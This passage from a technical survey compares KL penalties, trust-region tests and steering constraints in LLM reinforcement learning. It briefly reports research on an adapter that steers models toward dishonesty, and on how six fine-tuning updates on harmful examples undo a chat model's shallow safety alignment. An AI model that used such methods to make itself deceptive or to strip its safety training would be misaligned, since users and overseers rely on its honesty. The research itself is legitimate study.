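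Both alternatives remove most of the length bias by not using the maximum. But even a token whose probability falls from 0.9 to almost zero then adds only 0.001 to the simpler score of a 1,000-token response. The simpler score also introduces a mild bias in the other direction. Long responses are less likely to exceed the threshold by chance, because an average over more tokens fluctuates less.

### The case for testing the mean

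FlashREINFORCE, which Hu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, tests only the mean of the two-outcome KL over a response. It trains language models, including tool-using agents, on one response per prompt. Because generation runs in parallel with training, responses in their experiments typically came from a policy four to eight updates old.

Their main reason for using the mean is that response lengths vary widely in this kind of training. A threshold on the mean has the same scale at every length, whereas a maximum depends on the most changed token and a product of ratios accumulates over the whole response. They had also tried limiting the geometric mean of the ratios to between 0.999 and 1.001, but that filter rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

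The paper recommends a default threshold of 0.05 nats, but its experiments use 0.001 to 0.01. Even at 0.003, the test rejected only 0.13% of responses in a 4,000-update run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

The runs without the test scored somewhat lower but did not collapse. Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 6,000 updates with and without the test, keeping the ratio weighting in both runs. After nearly 4,000 updates, the average scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 were almost equal, at 30.8% with the test and 30.7% without. The run with the test then pulled ahead and finished at 33.7%, against 30.6%. It led at all seven evaluations after update 5,000, by 1.9 points on average, and the final gap of 3.1 points was the largest of the seven. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the run without the test was still stable after 1,000 updates and scored 64.0% on three benchmarks. Two runs with the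 test scored 66.5% and 64.7%, though the second also reused the expert routing recorded during generation.

The theory behind FlashREINFORCE doesn't justify the test directly. Hu and colleagues show that the surrogate's error is at most

$$A_{\max}T^2\bar\kappa,\qquad \bar\kappa=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{c}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid c)\parallel\pi(\cdot\mid c)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the generating policy, $\pi$ the current one, and $A_{\max}$ the most that one token choice can change the expected reward. The bound takes an average over positions, but at each position it uses the worst case over all contexts $c$. The test, by contrast, covers only the contexts in one sampled response, and at each of them only the probability of the sampled token, so passing it puts no upper limit on $\bar\kappa$. The bound would also be far too loose at the thresholds in use: with $\bar\kappa = 0.001$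 and 4,096 tokens, it is nearly 17,000 times $A_{\max}$.

### Masking single tokens

Hu and colleagues also applied the same two-outcome KL test, with the same threshold of 0.001, to individual tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with the whole-response test was stable for 2,160 updates and ended at 53.1% on the AMC 2023 competition problems. Training with the token-level test reached 51.9%, then fell to 26.3% by update 1,237, while the training reward dropped from 0.18 to 0.01. They attribute the collapse to masked tokens that remained in the contexts of later tokens.

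That may be part of the reason, but the threshold is also much stricter for a single token than for a mean, since a token that moves from 50% to 53% exceeds it. The token version also dropped every token above the threshold, even when the update would have moved the token's probability back towards its value under the generating policy.

DPPO, from Qi and colleagues, also masks single tokens, but it blocks an update only if the divergence at that position exceeds a limit and the update would move the sampled token's probability further from its original value. It always keeps corrective updates, which move the probability back. PPO has the same one-sided structure but tests the probability ratio instead of the divergence. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved.

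To find out which updates cause training to collapse, Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should come close to 100% accuracy on them. DPPO did, but training without a trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate. They then stabilized the unrestricted algorithm by blocking updates only on tokens that were in below-average responses and had already fallen in probability by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. Blocking such updates only after a fall of 0.8 didn't prevent the collapse.

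This is the strongest evidence here that a small tail can ruin a training run, but it doesn't rule out testing the mean. By Pinsker's inequality, a fall of 0.5 in one token's probability implies a KL of at least 0.5 nats. If 0.5% of the positions in a response changed that much, they would add at least 0.0025 nats to its mean, which is over the 0.001 threshold that worked for Li and colleagues. A single such change in a 4,000-token response might add only about 0.0001 nats, and the response could pass.

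DPPO learned faster and scored higher on AIME than GRPO with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, even when GRPO used replayed expert routing and DPPO didn't. It also raised the reward faster in two RLHF experiments, where the reward came from a learned model instead of a program that checks answers.

DPPO doesn't strictly enforce its limit. All positions share the model's parameters, so updates from other tokens can still increase the divergence at a position where the mask has blocked the gradient.

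### Projecting instead of masking

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, pull a distribution back to the limit instead of discarding its gradient. If the KL at a position exceeds $\epsilon$, their program replaces the new distribution $\pi$ with the closest one that satisfies the limit. This is a weighted geometric average of the new and old distributions:

$$\pi_{\text{proj}}(z)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}(z)+\log\pi(z)}{\eta+1}\right).$$

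The program searches for the $\eta$ that brings the KL to the limit. For example, if an update moves two tokens' probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10 and the limit is 0.05 nats, the projection gives about 66–34. The reward part of the loss uses the projected probabilities, and the gradient passes through the projection, so a position over the limit still contributes to learning. A second term pulls the model's actual output towards the projected one, because otherwise the limit would constrain only the projected probabilities and not the model's own.

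Only a small fraction of positions need the projection, about as many as PPO would clip. With Qwen3-8B and GRPO, replacing clipping with the projection raised accuracy from 64.0% to 69.1% on held-out problems from the training dataset, and from 54.1% to 55.1% on a collection of other mathematics tests. The difference was largest with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses whole-response ratios. Its accuracy on the held-out problems ended at 0% with clipping and 70.6% with the projection.

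Becker and colleagues also varied the KL limit. A tighter limit slowed training without lowering the final success rate, while a looser one made the final result worse. Their experiments show that the projection has an advantage over clipping, but they didn't compare it with a limit on the mean.

### Limits that depend on position

DPPO and TROLL apply the same limit at every position. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that early tokens need a tighter limit, since a change at position $t$ affects the contexts of all $T-t$ tokens after it. A limit on the mean over the whole response does not account for position, so all the divergence it allows can fall at the start.

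Their method, CPPO, adds a running budget to DPPO's token mask. It keeps an update that moves a token further from the generating policy only if

$$w_tD_t\le\min\{\delta,\ \delta+\delta_bW_{t-1}-S_{t-1}\}.$$

Here $D_t$ is the TV at position $t$, and $w_t$ is a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. $W_{t-1}$ is the sum of the weights over the earlier tokens, and $S_{t-1}$ is the sum of their weighted TVs. The limit on a single token therefore rises from $\delta$ to $1.25\delta$ over the response, unless earlier tokens have used up the budget.

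For Qwen3-1.7B, Mao and colleagues set $\delta = 0.15$ and $\delta_b = 0.015$. Suppose for simplicity that all weights are 1. If the first ten tokens each have a TV of 0.025, the limit for the eleventh falls from 0.15 to 0.05. If the next ten tokens have a TV of 0, the limit returns to 0.15.

Unused budget accumulates, so a long response can still dilute later changes. After 1,000 unchanged tokens, about 110 consecutive positions could each have a TV of 0.15 before exceeding the budget. For the models without earlier instruction tuning, the program also sets $\delta_b$ separately for each response, at the 90th percentile of its divergences, within a fixed range. A response that has drifted widely can therefore get up to twice the budget of one that has hardly moved. Mao and colleagues chose this to avoid masking too many exploratory tokens early in training.

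### A direct comparison of the rules

Mao and colleagues also ran the maximum and mean versions of Trust Region Masking, using the thresholds from the original paper. The table gives each run's highest average score, in percent, on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Rule | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clipping | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
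| Maximum test on whole responses | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Mean test on whole responses | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The mean test beat the maximum test on all four models, by only 1 to 2 points on the three smaller ones but by nearly 29 points on the largest. The largest model is a mixture of experts and could write up to 16,000 tokens, twice as many as the others. Both the length bias and jumps in routing could have made the maximum test reject too much useful data, and a looser threshold might have worked better. The result is good evidence against reusing one maximum threshold across models and response lengths, but weaker evidence against using the maximum at all.

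The mean test also performed nearly as well as DPPO, and outperformed it on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Whole-response tests and token masks can therefore perform about equally well, even though Hu and colleagues' token version collapsed.

CPPO and DPPO used the same divergence estimate and the same $\delta$, so the budget and the position weights account for the difference in their results. On Qwen3-1.7B, adding either one alone improved on DPPO. The score fell when Mao and colleagues randomly shuffled the position-dependent limits across positions, which supports the argument for stricter limits on early tokens.

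They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the combined maximum and mean test, using the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 nats that had worked together for Li and colleagues. The combined test matched DPPO but did worse than CPPO with the same two thresholds. Mao and colleagues conclude that the running budget explains CPPO's advantage. However, the combined test discards whole responses while CPPO masks single tokens, so CPPO also learns from the acceptable parts of those responses.

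## Penalties that protect the coherence of generated text

The trust-region experiments compared combining rules by training stability and test scores. A developer also wants the model's text to stay fluent and sensible, and a single large divergence can harm this out of proportion to its share of the total, because every generated token becomes part of the context for later ones. If fine-tuning gives an implausible token a 5% chance at one position, 5% of responses continue from a context that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The harm depends on whether the later text builds on the mistake or recovers from it, and researchers have found both.

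### Compounding errors and recovery

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) raised the sampling temperature, a number that divides the scores $z_i$ before the softmax, to let in implausible tokens. One common rule then samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. At one point in a story by Llama-3.1-8B, this rule kept 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. Coding agents using it at temperature 2 resolved none of 100 software issues, but resolved 46 to 62 with a rule whose candidate set doesn't grow with temperature. Several other rules stopped collapsing when the researchers chose the candidates at temperature 1 before raising the temperature. The collapse therefore came from the implausible tokens, not from extra randomness among plausible ones.

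Roush and colleagues describe the failure as small sampling errors that accumulate until the model can't recover. But at temperature 2 the text was incoherent from the first paragraph, so the experiment shows the effect of many implausible tokens rather than a single one.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning sometimes contained a single random token, such as a rare foreign character. The text after it mostly continued as if the token weren't there. Reinforcement learning made these tokens more common by rewarding correct answers whose reasoning happened to contain them. In the worst checkpoint, an automatic filter flagged 19.9% of responses. Excluding every token less than 0.00001 times as likely as the most likely token reduced this to 0.1%.

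Evidence of recovery goes back to 2019, when He, Zhang and colleagues found in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that a small model wrote almost equally well after its own text and after human text. The difference in automatic quality scores was below 1% and didn't clearly grow as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 60 words. The model produced reasonable sentences even after human text with its words shuffled.

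von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, corrupted one step in the reasoning of nine newer models, on problems that all of them could solve. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing "Wait", though the smallest model recovered less well. Recovery also took extra text. For the three models with 32 billion parameters, random characters lengthened the reasoning by 6 to 10%, whereas an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 53 to 167%.

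Fluent but irrelevant text was therefore more disruptive than gibberish. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that inserting random tokens into human text raised the model's loss on the next human token by 6.4, while inserting fluent generated text raised it by 8.7 to 9.6.

Mistakes in content can compound too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's past errors made further errors more likely on long tasks, and that keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped. According to the summary of earlier work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models have the same problem, but reasoning before each answer removes it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that if a task accepts only an exact match, the model cannot recover from a single wrong token.

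Most of these recovery experiments changed the text but not the model. After fine-tuning, the altered model that made the mistake also has to recover from it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested a closer case by steering models, which meant adding an irrelevant direction to their internal states at every token. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, and four smaller models did so in under 1%. When the 70B model was given an off-topic opening without steering, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5% of responses, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. With steering still active, it tried in 2 to 3% of responses and succeeded in about half of those attempts. These counts exclude silent corrections. Still, an occasional implausible token seems much less dangerous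 in an otherwise intact model than in one whose later predictions have also shifted.

### AntiPaSTO's coherence barrier

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) includes a penalty designed to catch rare spikes of incoherence. The method trains a small adapter that shifts a model's answers towards honesty at one setting and towards dishonesty at the opposite one. The main loss pushes the model's internal states in opposite directions at the two settings, and a separate term penalizes large changes in its next-token predictions.

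At each position, the program measures the TV from the original model and compares it with a budget based on the original model's entropy $H_t$:

$$\theta_t = 0.3\sqrt{H_t+0.1}.$$

The budget is about 0.095 when the original model is certain of the next token and 0.43 when its entropy is 2 nats. A position within its budget incurs no penalty. Beyond the budget, the penalty is

$$\phi_t=\lambda\log\frac{1-\theta_t}{1-\mathrm{TV}_t},$$

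which starts at zero and goes to infinity as TV approaches 1. This is a log barrier, but the budget isn't a hard limit, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the loss can outweigh a violation.

In the tablet example, the reference model's entropy is 0.36 nats, so the budget is 0.20 and the TV of 0.30 exceeds it by about 0.10. In the variant where "wine" starts at 0.31, the entropy is 0.89 nats and the budget is 0.298. The TV is still 0.30, but it now exceeds the budget by only about 0.002, so the change is barely penalized.

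The program combines the penalties with the version of the soft maximum that includes the factor $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. Suppose there are 100 positions where the original model is certain, and $\lambda=1$. One position with a TV of 0.9 has a penalty of 2.20. Ten positions with a TV of 0.274 have penalties of 0.22 each, which also total 2.20.

| Violations among 100 positions | Mean | Soft maximum, $\tau=1$ | Soft maximum, $\tau=0.1$ |
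|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a TV of 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.077 | 1.74 |
| Ten, each with a TV of 0.274 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.059 |

The mean is the same in both cases. For the single violation, the soft maximum at a temperature of 0.1 is 79 times the mean, and that position receives almost all the weight. At a temperature of 1, the soft maximum is 3.5 times the mean and the position receives 8% of the weight, so most of the dilution remains.

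### Entropy-dependent budgets

A larger budget makes sense at uncertain positions because they often have several acceptable continuations, whereas a position where the model is certain may be in the middle of a word. The sampling experiments support being strict where the model is certain. A rule that always keeps the 50 most likely tokens also resolved none of the issues at temperature 2, although its candidate set never grows. Roush and colleagues point out that this rule keeps all 50 even when the model is nearly sure of one.

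The support for being lenient elsewhere is weaker. In the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, entropy spiked at the positions where random tokens appeared, and this budget would be largest at those positions. High entropy can mean that many continuations are acceptable, or that a lot of probability is on unacceptable tokens.

### The ablation and the control questions

In one ablation on Gemma-3-1B, Clark removed the whole coherence constraint, and the steering score fell from 21.4 ± 5.5 to 5.2 ± 3.8, with three random seeds per condition. The score rewards answers that change in the intended direction, subtracts those that change the wrong way and penalizes changes on unrelated questions. The constraint therefore helped produce the intended change in this experiment, rather than only limiting it.

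The ablation does not isolate the effect of the soft maximum, because it also removed the TV measure, the entropy-dependent budget and the barrier. Testing the combining rule would require replacing the soft maximum with a mean, adjusting $\lambda$ to keep the overall strength comparable, and leaving everything else unchanged.

There is even less evidence about fluency. The main benchmark uses yes-or-no questions, so a high score doesn't show that the model can still write a coherent paragraph. Clark gives one example of longer answers in which the average loss per token stayed between 3.9 and 4.1 nats, but chose it as a clean demonstration. The training prompts also end before the answer begins, so the penalty applies only to fixed text and not to contexts that the steered model has generated.

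Coherent answers can also change in unintended ways. In the main result, with a score of 31.2, 29.9% of the honesty-related answers changed as intended and 1.9% changed the wrong way. But 47.0% of the answers to control questions also changed, compared with 13.4% when the model was simply told to be honest or dishonest. The control questions covered mathematics and arbitrary preferences such as a favorite color. The budget allows such changes. If the original model chooses "Yes" with a probability of 62%, lowering that to 38% reverses the answer with a TV of 0.24, which is within the budget of 0.26 at that position.

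### Total variation against KL for fluency

Clark prefers TV to KL because it is bounded, easy to interpret and proportional to the probability moved. The bound is useful because a barrier needs a natural endpoint, which TV has at 1. Qi and colleagues also found TV much more stable than probability ratios for unlikely tokens.

The paper's other reason is that KL permits "arbitrarily cheap moves on low-probability tokens" that add up to large shifts. Pinsker's inequality rules this out at a single position, because moving 10% of the probability makes KL at least 0.02 nats in either direction, whichever tokens are involved. KL with the fine-tuned model as the first argument is also better than TV at detecting implausible tokens. Suppose the reference model gives one token 99%, a synonym 1% and a gibberish token one in a billion, and fine-tuning takes 9 percentage points from the first token.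 TV is 0.09 whether the synonym or the gibberish token gains that probability, but KL is about 0.14 nats for the synonym and 1.56 nats for the gibberish token.

| Where the 9 points go | TV | KL, fine-tuned model first | KL, reference model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the synonym | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| To the gibberish token | 0.09 | 1.56 | 0.09 |

The budget here is 0.12, so AntiPaSTO's barrier would penalize neither change. A model could make the second change at every such position without penalty, and it would produce gibberish at about one in eleven of them. Much smaller shifts can also matter. If every position in a 1,000-token response had a 0.00022 probability of containing a random token, 19.9% of responses would contain at least one, which is the rate in the worst ZAYA1 checkpoint. The smallest TV budget is over 400 times larger than that probability.

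The complaint about KL is partly justified when the reference model comes first, because KL in that direction barely distinguishes the synonym from the gibberish. KL also grows with the square of a small shift, so many small changes add little penalty. But the barrier adds no penalty for them at all, as long as each stays within its limit.

Clark also states a bound on perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token on a text. If TV is at most $\theta_t$ at every position, with an average limit of $\bar\theta$, the claim is that

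$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{steered}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{reference}}}\le e^{2\bar\theta}.$$

This is false in general. The proof assumes that a TV of at most $\varepsilon$ keeps every token's log ratio within $\log\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$, or about $2\varepsilon$. This bound holds for every change within the TV limit only if the reference model gives the token a probability of at least $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, slightly over one half. If the token is unlikely, even a tiny TV allows a very large log ratio.

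Suppose that at every position steering lowers one token's probability from 1% to one in a million and spreads the difference over the others in proportion. The TV is 0.01, so the claimed bound limits the rise in perplexity to 2.0%. But that token's log probability falls by 9.2 nats, and the token appears at 1% of positions in text from the reference model. After subtracting the small gain on the other tokens, the average loss rises by 0.082 nats and perplexity by 8.6%. Lowering the probability further would raise perplexity without limit, while the TV would stay close to 0.01.

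The paper's bound on whole responses is sound if the TV limit holds in every context the models can reach. Under this bound, the two models' outputs can be paired so that they differ with probability at most $\sum_t\theta_t$. But with the smallest budget, this sum exceeds 1 after eleven tokens. Clark cites the recovery experiments by He and colleagues as a sign that the bound is pessimistic, but those experiments measured whether text stayed reasonable, not whether it matched what another model would have written.

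### A surrogate for summed KL

Entesari and colleagues penalize the sum of KL over positions and don't treat spikes specially. Computing the gradient of the true sum is difficult, because steering one token also changes the later contexts. They therefore approximate the KL at each position by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim q}[\delta_i],$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that steering makes to token $i$'s score and $q$ is the reference distribution.

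The surrogate approximates KL well for small changes but can miss a large rise in an unlikely token's score. If the score of a one-in-a-million token rises by 13, its probability rises to 31% and the true KL is 3.6 nats, but the surrogate gives 0.00008. A steering vector usually shifts many tokens' scores together, so a change this isolated may be hard to produce. The paper states explicitly that the surrogate isn't an upper bound on KL.

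On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they compared several penalties, measuring the summed KL in contexts from the reference model.

| Penalty | Reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Surrogate for KL | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| KL directly | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Squared size of the steering vectors | 8.39 | 0.92 |

The surrogate gave the highest reward, and its divergence was less than a third of that of unpenalized steering. The direct penalty probably did poorly because it was hard to optimize, since its divergence also stayed high.

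The two methods had similar fluency scores in a larger test of 500 prompts with the same model. The surrogate method scored 0.719 for diversity and 0.654 for coherence. The earlier steering method scored 0.726 and 0.663, even though its divergence on the 100 prompts was more than six times as large. Diversity measures how little a response repeats itself, and coherence measures how similar its overall meaning is to the prompt's. A response could score well on both and still contain a few nonsensical words, so it is unclear whether the extra divergence was harmless or caused damage that the tests missed.

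### Limiting the share of steered tokens

A developer can also limit how many tokens are steered. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with a fixed probability. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. Changing the emotion of the text required steering more tokens, with 70% achieving over 75% of the full effect.

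*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) presents two more careful ways to choose which tokens to steer. One method steers where the model's internal state is furthest from the desired behavior. The other also takes recent tokens into account and steers more when the text has drifted from that behavior for a while. In the table, Gemma 2 2B has a perplexity of 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token is steered against toxicity.

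| Share of tokens steered | Random choice | Current state | Current and recent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

Repetition followed the same pattern. About 1% of three-token sequences were repeats without steering, compared with 9% with full steering. With half the tokens steered, 4% were repeats when the tokens were chosen at random and 1 to 2% when they were chosen by the two selective methods. The selective methods also changed behavior more than random choice did when the same share of tokens was steered, so their better fluency didn't come from a weaker effect on behavior.

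Limiting the share of steered positions resembles a quantile penalty, because it restricts how many positions change but not how much each one changes. In the random-choice experiments, the best steering strength rose as the share fell. Something else has to keep the remaining interventions from becoming too strong, and every method in both papers also used safeguards such as preserving the size of the internal states and penalizing repetition. Steering also affects unsteered positions indirectly, because they follow text it has already influenced.

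The random-choice results also give a reason not to rely on the maximum per-token divergence to protect fluency. The steering was equally strong at every steered position, so the maximum was probably similar whatever share of positions was steered. Yet perplexity rose from 25.6 to 41.2 as that share went from 20% to 100%. The maximum would hardly change over that range, while the sum or mean would increase.

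## How far behavior can move under a limit at each position

A limit on the divergence at every position restricts the changes a developer wants as well as harmful ones. Suppose the limit is 0.5 nats of KL divergence, with the fine-tuned model as the first argument. A token with a probability of 1% under the reference model can then rise to at most about 22%. Making it practically certain requires a divergence of $\log(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6 nats.

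The two-outcome formula gives the highest probability that a token can reach under other limits.

| Probability under the reference model | Limit of 0.05 nats | Limit of 0.5 nats | Limit of 2 nats | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 0.7 nats |
| 10% | 21% | 50% | 95% | 2.3 nats |
| 1% | 5.5% | 22% | 58% | 4.6 nats |
| One in a million | 0.6% | 5% | 18% | 13.8 nats |

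A limit on the mean restricts individual token choices much less than a limit at each position. A mean of at most 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens allows a total of 10 nats, which is enough to raise two tokens from 1% probability to certainty and leave 0.8 nats for all other positions. A cap of 0.5 nats at each position allows a total of 500 nats but rules out even one such change.

How much a cap restricts a behavior also depends on how many chances the model has to produce it. Suppose a developer wants a reasoning model to write "Wait" and check its work, and the model could do so at ten places. If the cap lets the probability of "Wait" rise from 1% to 22% at each place, the chance that it appears at least once rises from about 10% to 92%. But if the behavior depends only on the first word of the response, its probability can rise only to 22%. A fixed phrase of three tokens that each start at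 1% could reach only about 1.1%, because all three must appear.

### The best policy under a penalty and under a cap

Take one context, and let $a_i$ be the expected reward if the model chooses token $i$ there, minus any penalties on later tokens. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the best distribution $p$ maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i a_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to $p_i$ must be the same for every token. That derivative is $a_i-\beta\log(p_i/q_i)-\beta$, and solving for $p_i$ gives the exponential form already familiar from RLHF and TDPO:

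$$p_i\propto q_i\,e^{a_i/\beta}.$$

Under a cap, the model instead maximizes $\sum_i p_i a_i$ with the divergence at position $t$ no higher than $\delta_t$. If the cap binds, the standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives the same form,

$$p_i\propto q_i\,e^{a_i/\lambda_t},$$

with a coefficient $\lambda_t$ that makes the divergence exactly $\delta_t$. If the best token can become certain for less than $\delta_t$, the cap doesn't bind and the policy always chooses that token.

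Both rules therefore reweight the reference model exponentially, but they respond differently to the size of the reward. Suppose a context has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the rare token's reward is 1 unit higher. Under a penalty with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy raises the rare token's probability to 99.6%. A cap of 0.5 nats limits it to 22%, which corresponds to a $\lambda_t$ of 0.30. If the rare token's reward is only 0.01 higher, the penalty keeps its probability at 1.1%, but the best policy under the cap still raises it to 22%, because the cap allows the same change for a small gain as for a large one.

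A limit on the expected sum would give every position the same $\lambda$, and the best policy would use divergence wherever it added the most reward per nat. With a separate cap at each position, divergence left unused at 999 routine tokens can't be moved to the one token that decides the answer.

### When a few tokens decide the outcome

The addition task in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* has this structure. The researchers trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out every step. After this training, the model got 48.8% of sums right when both numbers had eight digits. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

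Most of the model's errors came from leaving out a digit when copying a number to the next line, as if the number were the usual length. The model never recovered from this error, and it was noticeably less certain at these decisive tokens than elsewhere.

The method multiplies the KL term in each context by a weight based on the entropy $H$ of the pretrained model:

$$w=\left(1-\frac{H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{b}.$$

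The main experiment used $b=150$. The model's certainty, the quantity in brackets, averaged about 0.13 lower at the decisive tokens than at the others. If certainty falls from almost 1 to 0.87, the weight falls to less than a billionth, whereas a certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of 0.86. So in practice the method removes the penalty at the decisive tokens and keeps most of it elsewhere.

The model trained with this weighted penalty learned the longer sums much better than the one trained with the standard penalty. Its probability of choosing correctly at the decisive tokens rose and stayed high, while under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting level. In a test with nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 gave a slight advantage, though the error margins were wide. Performance dropped sharply at an exponent of 10,000, probably because even a certainty of 0.999 gives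 a weight of only 0.00005, leaving hardly any penalty.

The standard penalty may also have been too strong for a fair comparison. Its coefficient was 5, although the reward could not exceed 1. If the program averages both terms the same way, the best policy under that penalty can multiply the odds of a correct answer by only $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2. A smaller coefficient might have removed much of the difference without any weighting. The weighting would fail if the reference model gave a wrong token high probability, because the penalty would then be strongest at the token that had to change.

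### Training without the penalty

Many systems that train models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that these models move far from their starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. Its model scored 50% on AIME 2024, up from 30% for ordinary GRPO, but the paper's breakdown of this gain doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. Clipping still slows each change, since with the usual setting an update can raise a token's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%. But without the penalty, nothing limits the total change, and 17 such updates in a row would raise the probability to 22%.

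According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), several other projects also left out the penalty, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and still improved substantially. In the Skywork-OR1 project's test, the penalty soon drove the divergence towards zero, and progress on AIME 2024 stalled. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found only small differences between results with and without the penalty.

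The starting model may explain part of this disagreement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) suggests that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. For a model that already reasons well, the paper keeps the penalty and periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. This lets the model keep changing, but the penalty no longer ties it to its original behavior. The task can matter too. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this.

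Accuracy on the trained task also doesn't reflect some of the harm from removing the penalty. *APO* (2025) reports that a multimodal model reasoned better without the penalty but did worse on general benchmarks. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *CARE-RFT* for Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

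| Model | MATH accuracy | Score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Their remedy is to compare the policy with a mixture of the policy and the reference model. If the policy has a share $\alpha$ in the mixture, no token's log ratio can exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 0.22 nats for $\alpha=0.8$. Making a 1% token certain then gives a penalty of 0.22 nats instead of 4.6. The divergence at a position can't exceed 0.22 nats either, even if the policy gives no probability to any token the reference model would have written. Only a coefficient in the gradient is unbounded when a token's probability falls, although Li and colleagues describe the penalty itself that way. They report that their method matched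 unpenalized training on reasoning while restoring the base model's calibration.

### Weaker penalties where the model is uncertain

A less drastic option is to drop the penalty only where the model is uncertain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with Archer, the method in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. Within each response, the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy get no KL penalty and a loose clip, while the other 80% get a small penalty (coefficient 0.001) and a tighter clip. The reasoning is that high-entropy tokens tend to link steps of an argument, while low-entropy tokens mostly complete words or state facts.

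Qwen3-4B averaged 67.1% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with Archer and 61.6% with GRPO. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so removing a restriction can't by itself explain the gain. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 on the low-entropy tokens gave 29.4%, compared with 26.6% for zero and 26.2% for 0.005. With the coefficient at zero, entropy dropped quickly and the text became repetitive.

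This supports a small penalty on the confident tokens, but it is weaker evidence for exempting the uncertain ones, because the ablation varied only the coefficient on the confident ones. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) narrows the penalty further, applying it most strongly to the low-entropy tokens that contribute most to the drop in entropy during training.

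### Stronger limits on the first tokens

Sometimes a developer wants to limit change at a few decisive tokens because the model's safety training depends on them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base versions on harmful answers and found that the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Making the base Llama-2-7B begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

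Further fine-tuning can undo such training quickly, because it changes the same tokens most. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates on 100 harmful examples.

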